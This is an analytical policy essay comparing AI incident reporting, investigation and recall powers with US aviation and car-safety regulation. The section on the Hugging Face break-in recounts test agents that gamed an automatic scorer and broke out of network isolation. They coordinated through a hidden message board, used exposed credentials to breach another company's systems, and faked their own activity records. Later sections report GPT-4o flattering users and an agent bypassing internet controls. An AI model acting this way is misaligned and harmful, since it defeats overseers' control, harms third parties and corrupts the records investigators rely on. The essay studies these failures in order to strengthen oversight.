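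The same case shows how long a recommendation can go unadopted. Since 2008, the NTSB has asked for aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of other aircraft (WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026)). A Senate bill requiring the equipment fell one vote short in the House. The House then passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10, and by late July the two chambers had not agreed on a text. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that Congress could make the recommendations binding by requiring the agencies and companies to adopt them (Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026)). That might make sense after a particular disaster, but if Congress did it every time, the NTSB would have to weigh costs and industry objections as a regulator does, and would lose some of the freedom that makes its findings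 useful.

### Reporting rules for AI

Three sets of rules for reporting AI incidents now exist or are about to take effect. They appear here beside NHTSA's order:

| Rule | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's order | Serious crashes with automation on | 5 days | NHTSA | Each report, except items withheld as confidential |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents involving the most capable models, including deaths, other serious harm and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No duty to publish the reports |
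| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the urgent cases | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, broadly as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |

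The EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents even if they haven't signed the code. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits. Unlike an incident report, an audit can show how a company handles alerts before anything has gone wrong, but it will usually take place when nothing unusual is happening.

California's reporting deadlines are similar to NHTSA's, but its publication rules are much weaker. Anyone can look up an individual car crash and see the maker, the date and the injuries, whereas California will publish totals with the names removed, which will not show whether one developer has had the same failure five times. Secrecy is partly justified, since a report on a cyberattack may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but the state could withhold such details for a few months and publish the rest.

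California's definition also sets a high threshold. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Only one kind of incident requires no harm, which is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

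### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The test, called ExploitGym, ran on a network that was supposed to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve as set.

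Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service, and about 1,200 did. Agents then reached the internet through the service and found passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break into part of the company's live infrastructure. They downloaded four private collections of its code. OpenAI says the break-in did not affect its own customers' data.

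Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to an ExploitGym run. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed the break-in first, and OpenAI learned of its own part in it about a week after the attack ended.

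OpenAI could have found out sooner. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August describes several earlier signs, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) put in its headline:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
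- On 5 July staff investigating an outage found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew of, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time, and concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

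Much of the report is candid and specific, giving dates and describing failures that embarrass the company. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes it for including almost none of the models' reasoning and none of the employees'. The missing employee reasoning is the more serious gap. Someone decided on 27 June that the run could continue, and an investigator would want to know what that person had seen, whether they had authority to stop the run, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping it. OpenAI says it is reviewing its response process separately.

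The report also attributes the break-in to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. That combination may well have been rare, but the same report calls cheating on tests a common and long-standing problem, and OpenAI had seen agents use a message board and evade its internet controls weeks before. By the tests for an accepted failure, the general weakness was known and recurring before July, and OpenAI kept running the evaluation.

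### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI asked two outside organisations for an independent account. METR measures what AI models can do and how they behave, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that might misbehave. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the three researchers' six days of work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned two days but invited them back twice when they said the data were incomplete. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

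Wijk and colleagues received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and reasoned. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. This was enough for them to reach their own findings. OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to discover how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. Hiding the answers better would address the problem OpenAI described but do little about agents trying to deceive the scorer.

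Their terms left out a good deal. The agreement covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the first message boards in May and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not assess:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate
- how far the security breach extended
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
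- how well OpenAI had investigated, or whether its planned fixes would work

An accident investigator would care most about these questions. The researchers also could not run new tests on the research model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

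More than 7 percent of the records contained actions that agents had faked, mostly in small experiments with covering their tracks, whereas a car does not edit its own crash data. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using a model from another developer would have been safer, perhaps alongside Sol as a check.

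Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this problem because it doesn't need an invitation. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if companies would not grant it. That seems like the right goal, but the voluntary investigation still gave the public much more than OpenAI's report alone, within a month of the agreement.

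### Proposals for an NTSB for AI

PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* describes President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, which called for review boards modelled on the NTSB. The resulting Cyber Safety Review Board published a severe report on a break-in at Microsoft, but it had no subpoena power, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A new board would need stronger legal protection.

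Several bills followed the incidents of 2026. The board proposed in Senator Edward Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act is the most like the NTSB. It would have five members, subpoena power and no regulatory role, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. A draft from Senator Warner's office (2026) would instead put an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the Department of Commerce and let the commerce secretary choose some of its members, which could make it harder for the board to criticise the department. In November a bipartisan group proposed a cyber and AI review board, according to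 DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026).

Other bills concern reporting or enforcement. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department, which would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*). Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of a bill that would let the department suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, according to CFO Dive. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills.

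An AI investigator would need several things that Wijk and colleagues lacked, most basically a legal right to choose its own questions and dates. Developers would also have to keep records where their agents cannot alter them, and preserve a copy of any model involved so that investigators could test it under controlled conditions. The investigator would need a large computing budget and staff able to check the output of its own AI tools. Party status would suit these cases well. In July, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the maker of the shared software each held part of the evidence and could have corrected the others.

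Even if the developer replaced the model long before a 16-month investigation ended, findings about the company would still be useful. For example, a new model would not solve the problem of an on-call employee who lets a dangerous test continue. A board could also publish early facts within weeks, as the NTSB does with preliminary reports.

Compulsory investigations could also make companies less willing to look for problems or record them. The NTSB partly avoids this by leaving blame and penalties to others, which is a reason to keep an AI board separate from any agency that can suspend a model. Companies' fear of lawsuits is harder to address, because a board that publishes facts will help people to sue.

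### What counts as a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. People in aviation learn a great deal from near misses. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. Markey's bill would set up a similar voluntary, anonymised system for cybersecurity.

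NHTSA's order covers some near misses, because it requires a report when a car hits a cyclist, even if the cyclist is unhurt. It doesn't cover most others. If FSD fails to see a truck and the driver brakes in time, nobody has to report it.

OpenAI's June alert was a near miss that should have to be reported under an AI rule. Nobody had been hurt, so California's definition probably didn't cover it. Suppose a rule had applied to any agent that crossed a technical barrier without permission, with the clock starting on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June and a five-day deadline by 2 July, both more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. An early report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and called OpenAI, though writing it might have brought the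 problem to the attention of OpenAI's leaders.

Staff can apply a trigger based on barriers without predicting harm. They need only check whether the agent used a credential nobody had given it, reached a network it was not supposed to reach, or altered its own records. However, this trigger could produce too many reports. In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, its monitors raised a serious flag on about one task in 1,600. At that rate, a service handling ten million agent tasks a day would produce more than 6,000 flags a day. Developers would have to report individually only the cases that reached somebody else's systems or defeated a security control, and give monthly counts of the rest along with the number of tasks. Including the number of tasks would avoid the gap that makes NHTSA's reports so hard to use.

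Incident reporting is harder for chatbots because there is often no barrier to cross. When a model gives a distressed person dangerous advice, the only record may be a private conversation, and requiring developers to send such conversations to the government would scare people away from asking for help. A developer could instead report totals, such as how many conversations its monitoring flagged for self-harm with high confidence, and in how many of those the chatbot then broke the developer's safety rules. Investigators could read a particular conversation with the consent of the user or, after a death, the family. The 377 flagged messages alleged in the Raine case would then have reached a regulator as part of a total while Adam Raine was still alive, without identifying him.

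Invented facts often go unreported because nobody traces them to the model. Charlotin can count invented court citations because court filings are public and opposing lawyers have a reason to check them. Elsewhere, a regulator would learn more from regularly testing samples of ordinary answers than from waiting for complaints.

Any of these duties could backfire if a company had to report only what it noticed. A developer that watched its agents closely would file the most reports and look the most dangerous, just as a carmaker with good crash data does under NHTSA's order. The rule would therefore have to set a minimum level of monitoring, and the regulator would need to test that monitoring by planting a few known violations and counting how many the developer reported.

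## Recalls, withdrawals and pauses

After finding out why a product failed, somebody still has to repair it or stop selling it. In the United States, carmakers usually do this through a recall, in which they tell owners about a safety defect and repair, replace or refund the car free of charge. Many recalls are now software updates, so owners may not need to take the car to a garage. AI developers have no recall system, but they have withdrawn models and paused training, sometimes within days of finding a problem.

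### How the US defect process works

NHTSA's defects office sifts complaints, crash reports and company data for problems that deserve a formal investigation. Few get one. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), an audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019 and oversaw 966 recalls, but opened only 88 investigations. Makers often agreed to a recall before the agency got that far. A case that does become formal can go through four steps:

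1. In a preliminary evaluation, NHTSA asks the maker for its records and decides whether the evidence justifies going on.
2. In an engineering analysis, it tests vehicles, studies crashes in detail and compares the design with those of other makers.
3. If the evidence points to a defect, the agency presents it to the maker and asks for a recall. The maker then files a report describing the defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy.
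4. If crashes or complaints continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to check whether the remedy works.

The auditors found that 26 of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 had missed the agency's time targets, as had seven of eight from 2021. In the older group, preliminary evaluations had been open for an average of 617 days against a target of 120, and engineering analyses for 1,001 days against a target of 365. Eleven of the 27 were still unfinished, so the final averages must have been higher.

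Staff blamed the volume of correspondence, slow approvals and the time spent waiting for manufacturers. They also said they prioritized cooperative relations with the companies they were investigating. The office grew from 54 to 88 people between 2016 and 2021, but it opened about as many investigations each year as before. NHTSA now allows itself more time. Its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives eight months for a preliminary evaluation or recall query and 18 months for an engineering analysis.

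### Misuse as a defect

A car can have a safety defect even though every part works as its engineers intended. In September 2016, four months after the Williston crash, NHTSA (2016) issued guidance on automated features. It asked makers to account for "any foreseeable misuse", though it did not require systems that "never fail". It also classed software that creates an unreasonable safety risk as a defect "compelling a recall". ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, explained at the time that a semi-autonomous system could face a recall if it did not allow for distracted drivers who fail to retake control.

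*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed NHTSA's Autopilot investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said the gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. On this reasoning, the maker is responsible for misuse that its design encourages and that it could reduce at a reasonable cost. Carmakers can object that people misuse every car, and that NHTSA does not recall sports cars because their powerful engines invite speeding. But a sports car, unlike a car with Autopilot, gives its driver no reason to think that something else is watching the road.

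NHTSA had already published this principle when it closed its first Autopilot case in January 2017, but a recall based on it did not come until almost seven years later.

### The Autopilot recall

The investigation that led to the recall began on 13 August 2021 with crashes at emergency scenes. Its timetable can be set beside the agency's targets:

| Step | Opened | Ended | Time taken | Target at the 2023 audit | Target now |
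|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | August 2021 | June 2022 | 10 months | 120 days | 8 months |
| Engineering analysis | June 2022 | April 2024 | 22 months | 365 days | 18 months |
| Recall query | April 2024 | Apparently still open | Over 31 months | 120 days | 8 months |

The first two steps each took less time than the agency averages that auditors had found for 2018 and 2019, so the delay was not peculiar to Tesla. But an open investigation does not stop sales. The Model Y that hit a truck in Warrenton in July 2023 was a 2023 model, built while NHTSA was already investigating Autopilot.

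NHTSA began discussing its conclusions with Tesla in October 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company decided on 5 December to recall the cars to resolve the case, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, almost every car Tesla had equipped with automatic steering for the US market since 2012. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, which it described as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse".

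The report also mentions nine warranty claims that might be related, while NHTSA had found 211 frontal crashes. Warranty claims are a poor way to find this kind of defect, because a driver who wasn't watching the road has no broken part to bring in for repair.

The remedy was a free software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that overriding the steering would also cancel the cruise control
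- stricter attention checks as the car approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver switched Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings
- larger alerts, placed higher on the screen in two models

None of these changes improved the car's ability to detect a crossing truck or a parked fire engine. They also did not keep Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, although Tesla wrote in its own report that it intended the steering for controlled-access highways. The update followed from how the agency had framed the defect. If the fault is that drivers stop paying attention, more warnings are a relevant remedy, and nobody could have fixed the car's perception with a few months of programming. But the remedy still left the driver as the only protection against hazards the car could not detect.

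### Checking whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, on the same day it closed the engineering analysis. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In nine of them the car hit something in its path, in six it lost traction, and in five the driver had apparently cancelled the steering by accident. None of the crashes had a reported injury.

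Twenty crashes in four and a half months may be an improvement. In about a year to August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types. At that rate, there would have been about 80 in four and a half months. The comparison is rough, because cars received the update at different times and Tesla often reported crashes late, so some may have been missing from the April count. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles its cars had driven each week with the remedy, without it, and with Autopilot off. Those figures would make it possible to compare crashes per mile, which is much more informative than a count.

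NHTSA also had doubts about the remedy itself. When its engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found that the update had not changed when the warnings began. Owners of existing cars had to turn on the one-pull option in a menu, and could turn it off again, even while driving. In an interview with Fortune (2024), Koopman questioned how Tesla could call something a remedy if it stayed off unless the owner switched it on. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring after the recall, so NHTSA had to check a remedy that was still changing.

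Tesla had meanwhile sent out other updates, to reduce crashes on wet roads and in high-speed turn lanes, without including them in the recall. NHTSA had raised both problems with the company beforehand and wanted to know why the updates were left out. A manufacturer that fixes a hazard without a recall may protect drivers sooner, but it avoids declaring a defect and leaves the public with no recall record to check the fix against.

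NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8 percent of the recalled cars (2,007,492) had the update by January 2026. Few recalls that require a garage visit could match this, but the figure only measures delivery of the update. The query has moved slowly. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) records that on 14 August 2024 Tesla asked for more time on some answers that had been due on 1 July, and the agency agreed a week later. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the query or published a conclusion. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), compiled after the Fairfield crash in October, lists no closing date.

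Other Tesla cases have been easier to settle. The company recalled cars in February 2025 for losing power steering, though it had begun distributing the software fix in October 2023. According to The EV Report, NHTSA found that complaints fell after the update and closed the case. The number of complaints is a reasonable test of a steering fix because drivers notice heavy steering and report it, but they seldom report their own inattention.

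In April 2026 the agency also closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. The cars had been hitting gates and other parked cars. According to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*, Tesla's updates improved the detection of obstacles and blocked cameras, so a software remedy can address perception directly. These crashes happened at low speed and hurt nobody, which makes a fix much easier to develop and verify. FSD's trouble with poor visibility is harder to fix, and Tesla itself estimates that its FSD update would not have helped in most of the crashes under investigation.

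### Why known failures stay in service

A company that stops selling a feature loses money immediately. Digital Trends puts the US price of FSD at $99 a month, so for every million subscribers at that price, suspending it would cost Tesla $99 million a month in lost revenue or refunds. The harm from leaving it on is uncertain and falls partly on other people, and Tesla will pay for some of it years later through court judgments. Software recalls have made defects cheap to repair, which encourages makers to agree to recalls but also removes much of the financial penalty for shipping the defects.

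A carmaker can sell a car without proving to NHTSA that its driver assistance is safe. If the maker refuses a recall, the agency must gather enough evidence to defend a recall order in court, and the maker holds most of that evidence. When NHTSA wants a quick result, it therefore has a reason to accept even a weak remedy that the maker volunteers. This may explain why Tesla could recall two million cars while rejecting the analysis behind the recall.

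A known fault also looks safer as time passes. When NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers had known for years that hot gas could damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The design allowed for no damage, but when seals came back damaged from early flights, engineers studied the problem, found a safety margin and accepted the damage. They then judged later damage by the new standard. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She did not think the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. They mostly followed NASA's procedures, but the standard for acceptable risk had moved a little at a time.

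Months without a serious crash are evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a known flaw will never cause a serious crash and that it will cause one a year on average. After one month without a crash, the probability that the flaw is dangerous should fall from 50 to about 48 percent. After a year without one, it should still be about 27 percent, so a quiet year is far from proof that the flaw is harmless.

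A crash should reverse this drift but often doesn't, because the maker can blame the driver. In 2017 NHTSA closed its first Autopilot case partly because systems across the industry could not brake for crossing trucks, a failure so common that it had become the standard. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alert about a kind of message board that colleagues had already seen in May.

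### Withdrawals and pauses at AI companies

AI developers have sometimes stopped much faster than Tesla did. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and even endorsed their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version three days later. That May it admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because trials with users looked good. It had no pre-release test for flattery.

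Later cases involve more capable models. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused much of its latest models' reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

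In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past controls on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

| Case | What stopped | What followed |
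|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | A new version of a model in service | OpenAI restored an earlier version and has since moved on to later models |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | An Anthropic model in service | The suspension ended after 18 days |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of the training of its latest models | Training resumed the same month |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | The pause on training lasted several weeks |
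| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, beyond the run at fault | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight weeks after the incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A release planned for October | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead |

These decisions somewhat weaken the warning from driving, because frontier developers can evidently put safety ahead of a launch date, at least for a few weeks. Tesla kept selling Autopilot for the 28 months between the start of the investigation and the recall, whereas OpenAI gave up a planned release because the model did not stay within its authority reliably enough, apparently before it had harmed any customer.

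But most of the AI cases concern models in training or not yet on sale, and car companies have also stopped at that stage. Uber halted its road tests after the death in Tempe. Even Tesla has withdrawn a bad update quickly. In October 2021 Musk announced a return to the previous test version of FSD, about a day after the company released a new one that gave false collision warnings. Going back to an earlier version is easy, but it brings back that version's faults. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so restoring the older model did nothing about whatever may have gone wrong in his conversations.

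Withdrawing a product that people rely on is harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that it brought the older model back for paying customers within days. But customers went without Claude Fable 5 for 18 days while it was suspended. No major developer appears to have withdrawn a general-purpose model for good because it fabricates information or is vulnerable to prompt injection. Developers treat those weaknesses as normal for the technology, much as carmakers once treated their systems' failure to detect crossing trucks.

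The pauses also depended on each company's own judgement, and the companies can change their rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but the version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

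A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, it may lose customers and influence to a less careful one, and the world may be no safer. But if every developer reasons this way, those behind never stop, and the leader stops only when its lead is large. Dropping the old pledge did not end voluntary restraint, since Anthropic paused some work that summer without it, but it did leave outsiders with less to hold the company to when a pause becomes expensive.

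### Who can order a withdrawal

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If necessary, it can require the developer to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

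The Commission therefore has some advantages over NHTSA, since it can act on a serious, well-founded concern about a risk at EU scale without waiting for deaths. It may still be slow, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply and because the Commission, like NHTSA, will depend on companies for much of its evidence. Its powers are only a few months old, and nobody yet knows how they will work against a company that resists.

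No US agency appears to have a general power to order an unsafe model off the market, and Congress does not appear to have passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department suspend the most dangerous models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete models built from its users' pictures. That case concerned how the company obtained and used the pictures, so it is a weak precedent for acting against a model that fabricates information or exceeds its instructions.

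### What counts as a defect, and as a repair

Every language model gives some wrong answers, so a regulator that treated each wrong answer as a defect would have to ban the technology. NHTSA's Autopilot decision offers a better test. The agency compared what the system let drivers do with how well it kept them engaged, and found the engagement checks too weak for such a permissive system. It did not require Tesla to detect every truck.

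The same comparison would work for an AI agent. Suppose a developer lets its agent run commands on live systems and relies on users to approve each one. If tests show that users approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the check is too weak for the agent's powers. The developer could correct the defect by strengthening the check or reducing the powers, even though the model would still occasionally propose a bad command. A chatbot that only drafts text has fewer powers and needs less protection. This approach is less useful for chatbots that talk to people in crisis, because the conversation itself can cause harm. A regulator would have to define the defect by the model's conduct, such as continuing to give details of suicide methods after a user has disclosed a plan to die.

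Checking the repair would be harder than in most car recalls. A developer could easily deliver a fix to a model on its own servers, where the equivalent of Tesla's 98.8 percent would be close to 100, but the regulator would still need to know whether the failure had become rarer. Testers could start with the cases that exposed the problem. Because a developer can train a model to pass known cases, testers would also need cases the developer had not seen, preferably from someone outside the company.

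In OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks, its monitors raised a serious flag on about one in 1,600 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks. To be 95 percent confident that a repair had cut this rate to below one in 3,200, testers would need about 9,600 tasks without a serious flag, by the same formula that RAND used for fatal crashes. A machine can run that many quickly. But the result means little if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the regulator should also compare rates in real use before and after the repair.

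A repair can also create new faults or stop working. OpenAI intended its GPT-4o update as an improvement, and Tesla altered part of its recall remedy after installing it. Because a developer may change a model every few weeks, a single check at the end of a case would soon be out of date. The developer would have to repeat the tests for each new version and report if the old failure came back.

### Open weights and approval before sale

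None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot correct copies on other people's machines. Tesla had a list of owners and a direct connection to their cars, yet 23,728 recalled vehicles still lacked the update two years after the recall. People who run an open model may not want the correction, particularly if it blocks something they use the model for. The European Commission could make a developer stop distributing the model and might persuade cloud companies to stop offering it. Both steps would reduce casual use but would not reach the copies on private machines.

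Most of the protection for open models therefore has to come before release, which is one reason to consider requiring approval in advance. Europe already requires it for driver assistance, so the burden of resolving doubts about a system falls on the company that wants to sell it. Under the US process, the product stays on the road while such doubts are unresolved. China is also moving towards stricter entry rules. Digital Trends reports that China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect in July 2027 and calls for confirmatory testing by third parties.

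Requiring approval can also lead to deaths if a regulator holds back a product that would have prevented crashes. Approval also does not guarantee that known weaknesses are gone. The Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026, weeks after NHTSA upgraded its investigation of the system's performance in glare and fog. The EU-wide vote, once due in October, will take place in December at the earliest, according to Digital Trends, and Germany supports approval.

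Approving every version of every AI model would be slow, and testers could not cover every use in advance. Regulators could instead require approval only for steps that are dangerous or hard to undo, such as publishing the weights of a model with critical cyber capability or letting an agent make payments without a person's consent. A developer could then update a chatbot's ordinary answers without approval, but would have to show that any of these steps was safe before taking it.
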